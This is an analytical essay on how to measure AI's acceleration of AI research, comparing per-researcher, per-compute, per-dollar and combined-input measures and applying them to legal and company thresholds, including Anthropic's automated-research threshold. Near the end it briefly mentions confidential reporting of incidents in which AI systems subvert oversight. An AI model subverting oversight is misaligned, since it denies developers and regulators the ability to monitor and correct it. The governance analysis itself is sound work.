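Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Epoch AI also estimates that final training runs used only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If both estimates applied to a single budget, labour would account for about 36 percent of spending excluding final runs. With a labour exponent of 0.36 instead of 0.55, researchers who work four times as fast make research about 1.6 times as fast, rather than 2.1 times.

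The method works only if developers spend efficiently. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a theoretical model of automated research, also assumes that developers allocate labour and compute to get the most research from them. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that even if developers misjudge the balance, their spending still shows how valuable they believe each input is.

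But a developer may value researchers at more than it spends on them. Few people can do the work at the highest level, and paying them more doesn't make them think faster. If a company would spend another billion dollars on excellent researchers but can't find them, labour's share of its costs understates the labour exponent. Shares based on salaries alone understate the exponent further because they leave out stock.

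Cunningham and colleagues treat the compute that runs research agents as a third input, alongside people and compute for experiments, and found almost no data on what developers spend on it. Suppose a developer's total research budget stays constant while its spending on agents grows 100-fold, from 0.1 to 10 percent of the total. Economists usually weight an input's growth by the average of its starting and ending shares, here about 5 percent, so the growth in agents multiplies the combined input by 100^0.05, or 1.26. Dividing by an input that includes agents removes that part of AI's contribution from the result. A developer that wants to show how much AI helps should leave agents out of the combined input, or publish the figure both ways.

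### How easily can compute replace researchers?

The exponents 0.55 and 0.45, which underlie both Kwa's conversion of researcher uplift and Tadepalli's division of the credit, are Greenblatt's guess. In the Redwood Research post on Mythos, Greenblatt reasons that if researchers work X times as fast and have X times the compute for experiments, research should go X times as fast, so the exponents have to add up to 1. The split between them is a matter of judgement, and Greenblatt also finds 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, in either order. Greenblatt trusts the formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold.

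The uplift needed to double the pace of all AI progress varies widely across that range. Greenblatt's figure of 5.3 falls to 3.7 if the labour exponent is 0.7 and rises to about 21 if it is 0.3.

Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily compute and researchers can replace each other, using 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If compute can easily replace researchers, a company should buy much more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, meaning that compute per employee rose by about 2.6 percent when relative wages rose by 1 percent. On this evidence, a shortage of chips would not hold research back for long if labour were plentiful.

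The second version of Whitfill and Wu's model gives the opposite result. Researchers may need to test ideas on models almost as large as the best current ones, which keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, calculated as research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's models. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

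The two results differ because a unit of compute became far cheaper relative to wages, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. In both versions, spending shifted away from wages. That shift suggests that companies are replacing labour with the other input if its price is falling, but that they can't do without that input if its price is rising.

Neither result is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI in 2024 implies that research used nine times as much compute as final training runs, which is 27 times the ratio they assumed, though the definitions may differ. The headcounts also include staff who do no research.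 The first version has better data, but adding training compute to the regression changed the estimate, which should not have happened if that version were correct. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Suppose a developer doubles its pace of progress while its staff doubles and its research compute and training compute each grow eightfold. Suppose also that labour and compute start with equal weight.

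| How labour and compute combine | Growth in combined input | Progress per combined input |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of 2.58 | 4.6 | 0.43 |
| Elasticity of 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.63 |
| Elasticity of 0, counting near-frontier experiments | 1.0 | 2.0 |

In the last row, the developer can run no more near-frontier experiments than before, because the models have grown as fast as its compute. The extra researchers have nothing to test their ideas on, so the combined input hasn't grown and the whole doubling counts as a gain in productivity. The elasticity matters much less when the input is raw compute. Developers most need to find out whether experiments have to grow with the models.

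### A company with too little time

Substitution can be explored without data, using a thought experiment about two AI companies. A normal company has a year to do its research, while a slow company has one week. Both get the same total compute, but the slow company has only a fifth of the staff, and none of them are better than average. Most people would expect it to achieve far less. One guess is that the normal company would match the slow company's entire output in a tenth of its year or less.

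Having a fiftieth of the time would by itself cut the slow company's output by a factor of 8.6 if the labour exponent is 0.55, but by a factor of only 3.2 if it is 0.3. Someone who expects a tenfold loss, mostly from the lack of time, should therefore give labour a fairly large weight in the combined input.

The thought experiment then runs in the other direction. If making researchers 50 times slower reduces progress so much, making them 50 times faster should help about as much, and a company with vast numbers of fast, excellent AI researchers should progress at least ten times as fast as a normal one. This inference holds under Cobb–Douglas, where the gain and the loss are the same size, but not if the elasticity is 0.5. With equal weights, making researchers 50 times slower then cuts progress about 25-fold, but making them 50 times faster doesn't quite double it, because compute becomes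 the bottleneck.

Defenders reply that it would be a strange coincidence if today's companies were exactly at the point where more labour stops helping. The compute available for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the twelve years to 2025, and neither researchers nor chips ever became useless for lack of the other. But companies try to keep the two roughly balanced by spending on whichever is scarcer. The growth was also gradual, so people had time to change how they worked. The slow company suddenly has about 250 times as many chips per researcher as it is used to and would probably waste most of them. If the field had always worked under those conditions, it would have automated more of its experiments long ago, and the slow company would do much better.

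Another objection is that a thousand groups of AI researchers working side by side may make the same discoveries many times over. On one of the harsher estimates of this duplication, having 50 times as many workers is about as useful as having the same number work five times as fast. A combined input that counts every copy of an agent as a full researcher would then grow far faster than useful labour, making progress per unit of combined input look worse than it should.

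Experiments inside AI companies could provide better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive, or running a cheaper version with AI agents as the labour. Their cheapest suggestion is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Doubling may be too small a change for such a survey. With equal weights, doubling only the researchers multiplies progress by 1.33 if the elasticity is 0.5, 1.41 if it is 1 and 1.47 if it is 2.58, and few managers could tell these apart. Ten times the researchers would multiply progress by 1.8, 3.2 and 4.6 respectively. Managers would find a tenfold increase harder to judge from experience, but even rough answers could show which formula is closest.

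## How compute-rich and talent-rich developers compare under each measure

A *compute-rich* developer has a lot of research compute per researcher. A *talent-rich* developer has many researchers, or very able ones, relative to its compute. The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison between the two, as a hypothetical example shows.

Both start with 1,000 researchers, who cost $1 million a year each, and a unit of research compute costs $10 million a year. Developer A is compute-rich. It keeps its 1,000 researchers and triples its compute from 100 units to 300. Developer B is talent-rich. It doubles its researchers to 2,000 and keeps its 20 units of compute. Over the same period, AI raises researcher uplift from 1 to 2 at both developers. For simplicity, the AI tools cost nothing to run. The pace of progress, with Greenblatt's exponents, is

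$$Y = (uL)^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

The table gives the growth in progress under each denominator.

| Progress divided by | Developer A | Developer B | Which looks more accelerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time only (overall pace) | 2.40 | 2.14 | A |
| Researchers | 2.40 | 1.07 | A, by far |
| Research compute | 0.80 | 2.14 | B, by far |
| Dollars | 1.20 | 1.17 | A, barely |
| Combined input | 1.46 | 1.46 | Neither |

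Doubling the uplift multiplies the pace by 2^0.55, or 1.46, at either developer. At A, tripling the compute multiplies it by another 1.64 (3^0.45), for a total of 2.40. At B, doubling the researchers multiplies it by another 1.46, for a total of 2.14. Since AI has the same effect at both, A's lead in overall pace comes entirely from adding more to its inputs, which cost $2 billion a year against B's $1 billion.

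Dividing by a single input favours whichever developer expanded the other input. Dividing by researchers leaves A's figure at 2.40, because A hired nobody, so the figure includes everything the 200 new units of compute contributed. B's figure drops to 1.07, which on its own suggests that AI hardly helped. Dividing by compute makes A appear to have slowed down, at 0.80, while B's figure includes everything its 1,000 new researchers contributed.

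The dollar figures are close only by luck. A's spending doubles from $2 billion to $4 billion, and B's rises 1.83-fold, from $1.2 billion to $2.2 billion. If B had spent its extra billion on 100 units of compute instead of 1,000 researchers, its pace would have risen 3.28-fold and its progress per dollar 1.79-fold, with the same help from AI. Compute was the better purchase because B had so little of it. Progress per dollar therefore depends partly on how well managers divide spending between researchers and compute.

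The combined input grows 1.64-fold at A and 1.46-fold at B. Dividing progress by it removes each input's contribution at the rate that input adds to progress, which leaves 1.46 at both developers. Raising 1.46 to the power 1/0.55 recovers the uplift of 2.

This works only if the analyst has the right exponents. If the true values are 0.55 and 0.45, an analyst who uses Greenblatt's alternative of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute gets 1.73 for A and 1.32 for B. An analyst who uses 0.3 for labour and 0.7 for compute gets 1.11 for A and 1.74 for B. Two careful analysts could therefore rank the developers in opposite orders.

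Some people would also say that AI helped A more than B. If Tadepalli is right that faster researchers prompt a company to buy more compute, AI caused part of A's expansion. At constant prices, AI would then have doubled A's pace (2^0.55 × 2^0.45) but raised B's only 1.46-fold. The combined input doesn't count compute that a developer bought because of AI as an effect of AI.

The same tools may also produce different uplifts at different developers. Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 was for all research labour, and *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a higher figure, about 1.75, for research engineering alone. With a labour exponent of 0.55, these uplifts give combined-input figures of 1.27 and 1.36. A developer with a larger share of engineers would rightly have a somewhat higher figure, because AI would be helping it more.

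### Starting levels

Before AI arrives, the two developers have equal numbers of researchers, but A has five times the compute, so its research goes 2.06 times as fast. The table compares their starting levels.

| Progress divided by | Which developer leads | Size of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | A | 2.06 times |
| Research compute | B | 2.42 times |
| Dollars | A | 1.24 times |
| Combined input | Neither | None |

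These gaps arise because A has more chips per researcher than B, not because either developer has better researchers or tools. By the end of the period, A leads by 4.6 times per researcher and B leads by 6.5 times per unit of compute. A ranking by either level would mostly show how much of the other input each developer has.

Growth ratios are less sensitive to these gaps. If both developers had kept their staff and compute constant while AI doubled their uplift, the growth ratio would have been 1.46 for both under every denominator.

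### The effect of size

A and B differ in their mix of inputs, but size can also affect these measures when the mix is the same. If the exponents add up to 1, a developer with ten times the researchers and ten times the compute progresses ten times as fast. If they add up to 0.8, it progresses only 6.3 times as fast (10^0.8), so its progress per researcher, per unit of compute and per dollar is 37 percent lower than the smaller developer's.

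The sum could be below 1 partly because large groups duplicate work and spend time on coordination. Cotra doubts that hiring any number of people could have sped up Anthropic's research as much as AI has. Greenblatt's argument for a sum of 1 is about researchers who work faster, so it doesn't show that adding researchers helps as much. But size can also help, since a developer only has to build its software for running experiments once, whether 500 people use it or 5,000.

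Diminishing returns to size also distort growth ratios. If the exponents add up to 0.8, a developer that doubles both inputs raises its pace 1.74-fold. An analyst who assumes that they add up to 1 will calculate that the combined input doubled and get an acceleration figure of 0.87, as if research had become less productive. The analyst could correct for this by using the right sum, but can't infer it from budget shares, which always add up to 100 percent.

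The problem is worse for a developer that grows mainly by hiring. On one of the higher estimates of duplicated effort, doubling the number of researchers is only as useful as making the existing ones 1.32 times as fast. B's pace would rise 1.71-fold instead of 2.14-fold, and its combined-input figure would fall from 1.46 to 1.16. A hired nobody, so its figure would stay at 1.46, and even the fairest denominator in the example would make the compute-rich developer look better.

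The problem for small developers is noise. If one of ten researchers leaves and the pace of research holds for a while, progress per researcher rises by 11 percent, compared with 0.1 percent if one of 1,000 leaves. The figure may also improve just before the research gets worse, if the person who left had the best ideas.

Luck affects the numerator too. Suppose a small developer makes four important discoveries a year on average, at random times, and its staff and tools stay the same. It has about a 22 percent chance of making at least twice as many discoveries in one year as in the year before. A developer that averages 100 discoveries a year would almost never double its count by luck. Averaging over several years would reduce the noise but also blur the effect of AI tools that change every few months.

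### Where real developers stand

Anthropic is the easiest large developer to classify, because its stock-market filing gives both staff and spending. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 and $1.711 billion on personnel. Compute therefore made up 85 percent of the two combined, compared with 75 percent at developer A even after the expansion.

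These totals include the cost of serving customers, which Downing says was less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of the year. If a third of the third-quarter bill went to serving customers and every employee did research, compute would be 79 percent of research spending. Excluding salespeople, lawyers and other non-research staff would raise that percentage. Anthropic looks compute-rich on any of these counts, at least in dollars.

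Anthropic's payroll shows how hard it is to measure labour in dollars. Stock made up $1.1 billion of the quarter's personnel costs, or 64 percent, close to the 60 percent that Whitfill and Wu assumed. Without stock, labour would fall from 15 percent of combined spending to 6 percent. Dina also reports that personnel costs fell from $1.857 billion in the second quarter because some option awards had fully vested. Anthropic was almost certainly still hiring, since EconoTimes reports that its workforce grew 5.6-fold over 21 months. An analyst who measured labour by payroll would wrongly conclude that its staff had shrunk.

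Compute spending is also misleading over that quarter. It rose by almost 80 percent, judging by its share of revenue, but $5.0 billion of the third-quarter bill went on short-term compute at premium prices. At multi-year prices, all the third quarter's compute would have cost $8.2 billion if the premium was 50 percent, or $7.4 billion if it was 100 percent.

Anthropic's agents may already cost a substantial fraction of what its staff cost. If AI-driven work used 12 percent of research compute all quarter, as it did in the July week that EconoTimes covered, and research accounted for two thirds of the compute bill, that work cost about $0.8 billion, nearly half as much as all personnel. This is a rough calculation, since a share of compute is not exactly a share of cost.

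Much less is public about the other developers.

| Developer | Staff | Compute used | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 5,300 in all roles, September 2026 (reported) | Epoch AI estimates a total for all uses | $1.7 billion on personnel and $9.9 billion on compute, third quarter of 2026 (reported) |
| OpenAI | No comparable count | 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, for all uses (estimate) | Compute spending grows about threefold a year (estimate) |
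| Google DeepMind | No comparable count | Epoch AI estimates a total for all uses | No comparable breakdown |
| DeepSeek and Moonshot | No comparable count | Outside Epoch AI's estimates | No comparable breakdown |

OpenAI's share of world compute comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) is the best basis for comparing compute. It describes estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which cover the computing power each developer uses rather than owns because some developers mostly rent their chips.

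However, the estimates combine compute used for research with compute used to serve customers. Two developers might each use 100 units, with one using 80 to serve customers and the other using 20. The estimates would be the same for both, although the second has four times as much compute for research. A company with a popular chatbot could therefore look compute-rich even if its researchers had too few chips.

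Growth in compute spending is one of the few things outsiders can compare across developers. You estimates that it is fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. At those rates, if each developer's pace of progress doubled over a year, progress per dollar of compute would fall by half at Anthropic and by a third at OpenAI. But OpenAI's pace has risen about sevenfold by pretraining loss and not at all by benchmark indexes, so the choice of numerator matters far more than the difference in compute growth.

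Public figures can't confirm that DeepSeek and Moonshot are talent-rich developers, though people often think of them that way. The closest evidence comes from two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined, and describes many Chinese and open-model companies as "compute-poor".

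A company with little compute should look efficient per chip even if its researchers are average. With the example's exponents, a developer with as many researchers as a rival but a tenth of the compute progresses 35 percent as fast, so it makes about 3.5 times as much progress per unit of compute. Only a figure well above 3.5 would suggest unusual talent. Calculating the expected figure for a real company requires knowing how many researchers it has.

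The public data therefore aren't enough to rank these developers by progress per researcher, per unit of research compute or per unit of combined input. They do allow a rough comparison of Anthropic with its own past, using total staff and total compute spending. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to internal data comparable to what its own risk teams have. If other developers did the same, evaluators who had worked at two of them could compare the companies without publishing either one's numbers.

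Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep such details private. It told METR that the redactions in its assessment were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Much of the evidence that would help outsiders compare developers could therefore also help rivals catch up.

### Borrowed progress

A developer can improve its models with ideas that someone else paid to develop. It can read published research, study open models, hire people who learned what works while at a rival, or train a model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called *distillation*. All of this speeds up the developer's progress, but most of the cost appears in other organisations' accounts.

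*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute needed to develop each one. Among innovations that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. A company that adopts a published technique may need only enough compute to check that it works.

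Followers can also avoid repeating leaders' failed experiments. Denain and Wu explain that before the final training run, companies run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. Suppose a leading developer uses 90 units of compute on this exploration and 10 on the final run, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. A follower that knows which ideas worked might need only 20 units of exploration. It would then reach the same level with 30 units instead of 100, and its progress per unit of compute would be 3.3 times as high.

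Changing the denominator doesn't correct for progress borrowed from other developers, because that progress is in the numerator. Suppose two developers each gain 8 points a year from other people's work, while the large one adds 40 points of its own and the small one adds 2. The large developer's total progress is then 1.2 times what it achieved alone, and the small developer's is 5 times. The small developer's progress per unit of input is inflated fivefold whether the input is researchers, compute, dollars or a combination.

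Growth ratios can also be misleading. If the organisations that the small developer borrows from double their pace, its borrowed progress may rise from 8 points to 16 while its own stays at 2. Its total then rises from 10 to 18, an acceleration of 1.8 under every denominator, even if it has hired nobody, bought no chips and never used an AI tool. If AI had also doubled the developer's own progress to 4 points, the figure would be 2.0. The difference of 0.2 between no help from AI and a great deal of help would be smaller than the error in most of these measurements.

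A developer of any size can get a similar boost while catching up. If it goes from twelve months behind the leader to six months behind over a year, it covers eighteen months of the leader's progress in twelve. Todd raises the possibility that Anthropic, which had been lagging on the Epoch index, simply caught up.

Economic statisticians subtract the cost of bought-in materials from output. That could work for distillation when a developer pays for access to the stronger model, although access may cost far less than discovering the same techniques. Published research is free, so there is nothing to subtract. An analyst could instead count only improvements that were new to the field. But developers keep many discoveries secret, and a company that independently rediscovered one would get no credit.

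Borrowing also becomes harder near the frontier, because there are fewer stronger models to distil and fewer proven ideas to copy. A small developer's acceleration figure could therefore fall as it caught up with the leaders, even while its own researchers were becoming more productive.

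## Which measure suits thresholds in rules and company policies

Rule-makers need numbers to decide which developers a law covers, to decide when extra duties begin, and to work out what caused a speed-up. A measure that works well for one of these purposes can be useless for another.

### Which developers a law covers

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those with over $500 million in revenue the year before. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold from January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 is similar, and from 2028 it also requires yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, whatever the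 developer's revenue, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold.

None of these tests measures how fast a developer's models are improving, which is sensible when deciding which companies a law covers. A company needs to know in advance whether a law applies to it, and its accountants and engineers already record revenue and training compute. If coverage depended on an acceleration figure, a small laboratory could come under the law after one lucky year and drop out after the next.

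The revenue test misses a well-funded laboratory that doesn't sell anything yet. In California, such a laboratory would have only the lighter duties. The compute tests leave out most experiments and research agents. If final runs take a tenth of research compute, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024, a developer whose one large run falls just short of 10^26 operations could be using about 10^27 on research in total.

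Fixed compute thresholds also exempt more capable models every year. If training efficiency triples yearly, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, far below the Californian threshold and barely above the European one. A further test based on total research compute would cover laboratories that do a lot of research but have little revenue or only modest training runs, but it would require logs that most developers don't yet publish.

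### What company thresholds compare

The thresholds that deal directly with acceleration are in companies' own policies. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in effect since July has two ways to meet its threshold for automated research. OpenAI's levels come from its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, and Google DeepMind's come from the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

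| Threshold | Condition | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, full substitution | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost | Dollars |
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Capabilities improve twice as fast as before, plausibly because of automation | None, until one asks about the cause |
| OpenAI, High | As useful as giving every researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Researchers |
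| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | None |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than historical rates | None |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could replace any team of Google's AI researchers at comparable cost | Dollars |

The companies mostly use overall pace for their acceleration thresholds and cost for their automation thresholds. Only OpenAI's High level is per researcher. It describes parallel uplift, because giving each researcher an assistant adds workers without making anyone faster. Even if each assistant were as useful as a researcher, doubling the workforce would make research at most 1.46 times as fast with a labour exponent of 0.55. The Critical level is a fivefold speed-up, which would require researchers to become about 19 times as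 productive with the same exponent and fixed research compute.

The cost conditions depend on prices as well as ability. Suppose a system could already do all of Anthropic's research but cost 50 times as much as the staff. If the price of its work fell 13-fold in a year, as Roodman estimates for AI in general, it would then cost about four times as much as the staff and meet the first condition without becoming more capable.

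Full substitution also comes late. METR objected in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that the argument overlooked substantial acceleration before full automation. A pace threshold can catch this acceleration if someone can measure the pace. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises the Critical level on this point, because OpenAI doesn't define a "generational" improvement or how long "several months" is. It also points out that self-improvement was the only risk category in the GPT-5.5 system card without an outside evaluator.

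The same critique proposes that OpenAI halt when its models can complete half of all tasks that take a person two months, as judged by an independent body. This threshold is easier to check than a fivefold speed-up because it needs no baseline. But it measures what models can do, so a developer could pass it long before or long after its own research accelerated. Google DeepMind's acceleration level concerns acceleration itself but gives no number, so the company has to decide what counts as substantial.

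### How Anthropic came to meet its threshold

Anthropic is the only developer in the table whose acceleration threshold has had a public test. Its August 2026 risk report covered models up to 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low".

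The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had read the private version, calculated from the company's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

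In its review of 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) adds in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models hadn't.

The next day, Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, went further and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra based this on METR's newer estimate of a doubling up to October, with AI as the main reason for the continuing pace. This conclusion doesn't contradict the view about July, since the models had improved for three more months.

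Anthropic's stock-market filings changed over the same weeks. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet it.

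Both statements can be true because the policy allows Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling. Including expectation is useful because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for them will introduce its safeguards late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the redacted evidence.

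The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in such estimates. METR's later estimate of 1.9 had a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the interval kept the same proportions, a rule that required its lower end to reach 2 would take effect at a central estimate of about 2.5, while a rule that required only the upper end to reach 2 would take effect at about 1.4. Whoever writes a threshold should say how certain the evidence has to be, because that can matter more than whether the threshold is 1.8 or 2.2.

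How much certainty a threshold should require depends on what it triggers. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, complete logs of its internal AI development, systematic alignment assessments and stronger internal tests of its safeguards. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but writes that it can't commit to following them alone. Its own plans don't require it to slow down, so a false alarm would do fairly little harm, which favours an early trigger. A law that stopped a company from training new models would need stronger evidence.

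It isn't clear whether Anthropic's next risk report needs an outside review. Review was optional for the August report, and Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for one and had not. Anthropic must get a review when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that crosses this threshold. The company has now met the threshold because of models that don't yet exist, while its newest released model falls short. A rule could avoid this gap by attaching duties to the company rather than to a model.

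### How the cause brings denominators back

Anthropic's threshold seems to measure only the pace of progress, and a footnote confirms that doubling progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity. In the footnote's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, for a combined 9-fold gain. Doubling that pace would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

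If a developer's compute still triples, reaching 81-fold requires efficiency to grow 27-fold, three times the old rate of software progress. If compute grows ninefold, efficiency needs to grow only ninefold, twice the old rate, and half of the extra progress comes from added compute.

The policy distinguishes these cases by requiring that automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, "as opposed to other factors, such as increased headcount, compute, or general productivity". An evaluator applying this clause has to estimate how much progress the extra staff and chips would have produced without AI. That is the same calculation as dividing progress by a combined input, though the policy names no denominator.

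Inputs also affect the baseline. The pace has to be double both the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI and the rate it would expect now without such help. A company with more researchers and chips should expect faster progress even without AI, so hiring can raise the threshold.

The threshold also depends on which past period is the baseline. dprkay estimates that Anthropic's capability index has recently risen by about 29 points a year, up from roughly 15. If three earlier generations had together improved at 18 points a year, the threshold would be 36 points and the recent trend would fall well below it. A regulator would need to fix the baseline in advance. Otherwise, the company could choose it after seeing the results.

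The words "plausible" and "substantially" make this clause easy to satisfy. METR credits AI with about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration, while Tadepalli calculates 44 percent, and both shares are arguably substantial. The same is true for the two hypothetical developers from the previous section, which both more than doubled their pace. Measured in logarithms, AI accounted for 44 percent of the growth at the compute-rich developer and 50 percent at the talent-rich one. If the policy required AI to be the main cause, the result could depend on chip prices or the choice of exponents.

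Whether a threshold should include the cause of the acceleration depends on the duty it triggers. Closer monitoring of research agents makes sense mainly when agents do much of the research. Early warning to governments and to companies that run critical software makes sense whenever the pace of research doubles, whatever the cause. A rule could therefore require the warning based on pace alone, and base duties inside the company on both pace and cause. Anthropic suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with milder consequences may be sensible.

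### Testing each measure

A measure that triggers legal duties should track the risk, resist manipulation, be auditable, keep working if staff numbers fall, and treat large and small developers alike, but no single measure does all of this.

| Progress measured by | Tracks risk | Resists manipulation | Can be audited | Survives falling headcount | Treats sizes alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall pace | Well, for time to prepare | Partly | With access to internal models | Yes | Mainly near the frontier |
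| AI's share of the work | Partly, for loss of human control | Poorly | Code yes, research barely | Yes, but says little near 100% | Yes |
| Researchers | Poorly | Poorly | Yes | No | No, if compute grows differently |
| Research compute | Poorly | With complete logs | With complete logs | Yes | No, if staff grow differently |
| Dollars | Poorly | Poorly | Spending yes, prices less so | Yes | No, if prices differ |
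| Combined input | Fairly well, for feedback from AI to research | Poorly | With difficulty | No, unless agents count as labour | Only with the right exponents |

A developer that would exaggerate its acceleration to impress investors will understate it to avoid a duty triggered by a threshold. Suppose the duty begins at 2, and a developer with 1,000 researchers has a figure per researcher of 2.2. If it reclassifies 250 product engineers as researchers, the figure drops to 1.76. Nobody's work has changed, and the new label may be defensible, since some product engineers build tools that researchers use.

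A developer could lower its progress per unit of research compute in a similar way. If it has 60 units of research compute and relabels 20 units used to serve customers as research, the figure falls by a quarter. If the measure is progress per dollar, a parent company could charge its AI laboratory more for the same chips. When chips make up 80 percent of the laboratory's costs, a 30 percent price increase lowers its progress per dollar by 19 percent. If the measure combines inputs, the developer need only argue for favourable exponents. In the two-developer example, two defensible choices of exponents gave the compute-rich developer figures of 1.73 and 1.11 from the same data.

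AI's reported share of research can fall if a person formally approves each plan, because the project then counts as led by a human. Overall pace is harder to disguise, but a developer can leave its strongest internal models out of the calculation. Anthropic's own figure would have been lower without its newer internal models. In August, the company also publicly disclosed "Model 2", an apparently stronger model that it did not plan to release. A pace rule that covered only released models would not count whatever such a model contributed to research.

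For this reason an auditor needs access to unreleased models and to the raw data. METR's February review shows how small some errors can be. In its summary of a staff survey, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer, which nobody could have found from the published percentages alone.

Falling headcount is the most serious problem for the per-researcher figure. If a developer cuts its research staff from 1,000 to 10 without losing speed, the figure rises 100-fold. Dividing by a combined input with a labour exponent of 0.55 also fails, though less badly, because the result still rises 12.6-fold. The overall pace stays at 1. Duties that protect outsiders shouldn't begin merely because a company has cut its staff, although a cut this deep would be good reason to check who is supervising the agents.

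A threshold on overall pace could also catch small developers that add little to what the world's best models can do, since a developer can double its pace with borrowed techniques and still be far behind. A capability floor would fix most of this by limiting the threshold to developers whose best model, released or not, is within a stated distance of the leader's.

Climate policy has long distinguished between absolute and intensity limits. The European Union's emissions trading system caps total tonnes of greenhouse gas, while China pledged in 2009 to cut carbon dioxide per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 percent between 2005 and 2020. China met that pledge, but its total emissions rose by well over half because its economy grew faster than its carbon intensity fell. Per-researcher, per-compute and per-dollar figures are also intensities. If a developer doubles all its inputs and its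 pace of research, these figures stay the same, but everyone else has half as long to prepare.

### Combining measures and reporting them privately

Intensities are still useful for finding out why the pace has changed. Chan and colleagues advise reading metrics together. For example, they would worry if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in AI-generated research. Either change alone might have an innocent explanation.

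Combining measures can also make manipulation harder. A developer that labels some of its research compute as something else looks better under a limit on research compute, but its reported progress per unit of research compute rises. If a regulator treats both high research compute and a sharp rise in progress per unit as warning signs, mislabeling compute to avoid the first makes the second more likely. The check works best if both numbers come from the same log.

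Much of this information is commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that confidential reports to governments could cover the distribution of compute, compute's share of research spending, AI use in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI systems subvert oversight. The public might see only industry-wide totals.

Totals conceal less about each company than they seem to when there are only a few developers. If three companies report, each can subtract its own number and learn the sum for the other two. A total also can't show that a particular company has doubled its pace, so the regulator would need each company's figures, even if it published only totals or wide ranges.

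When a result is public but its evidence is private, readers have to trust whoever saw the evidence. A law could go further than METR's agreement with Anthropic and let the regulator, rather than the developer, decide which redactions are justified. The developer would still have a say, since some details could help its rivals.

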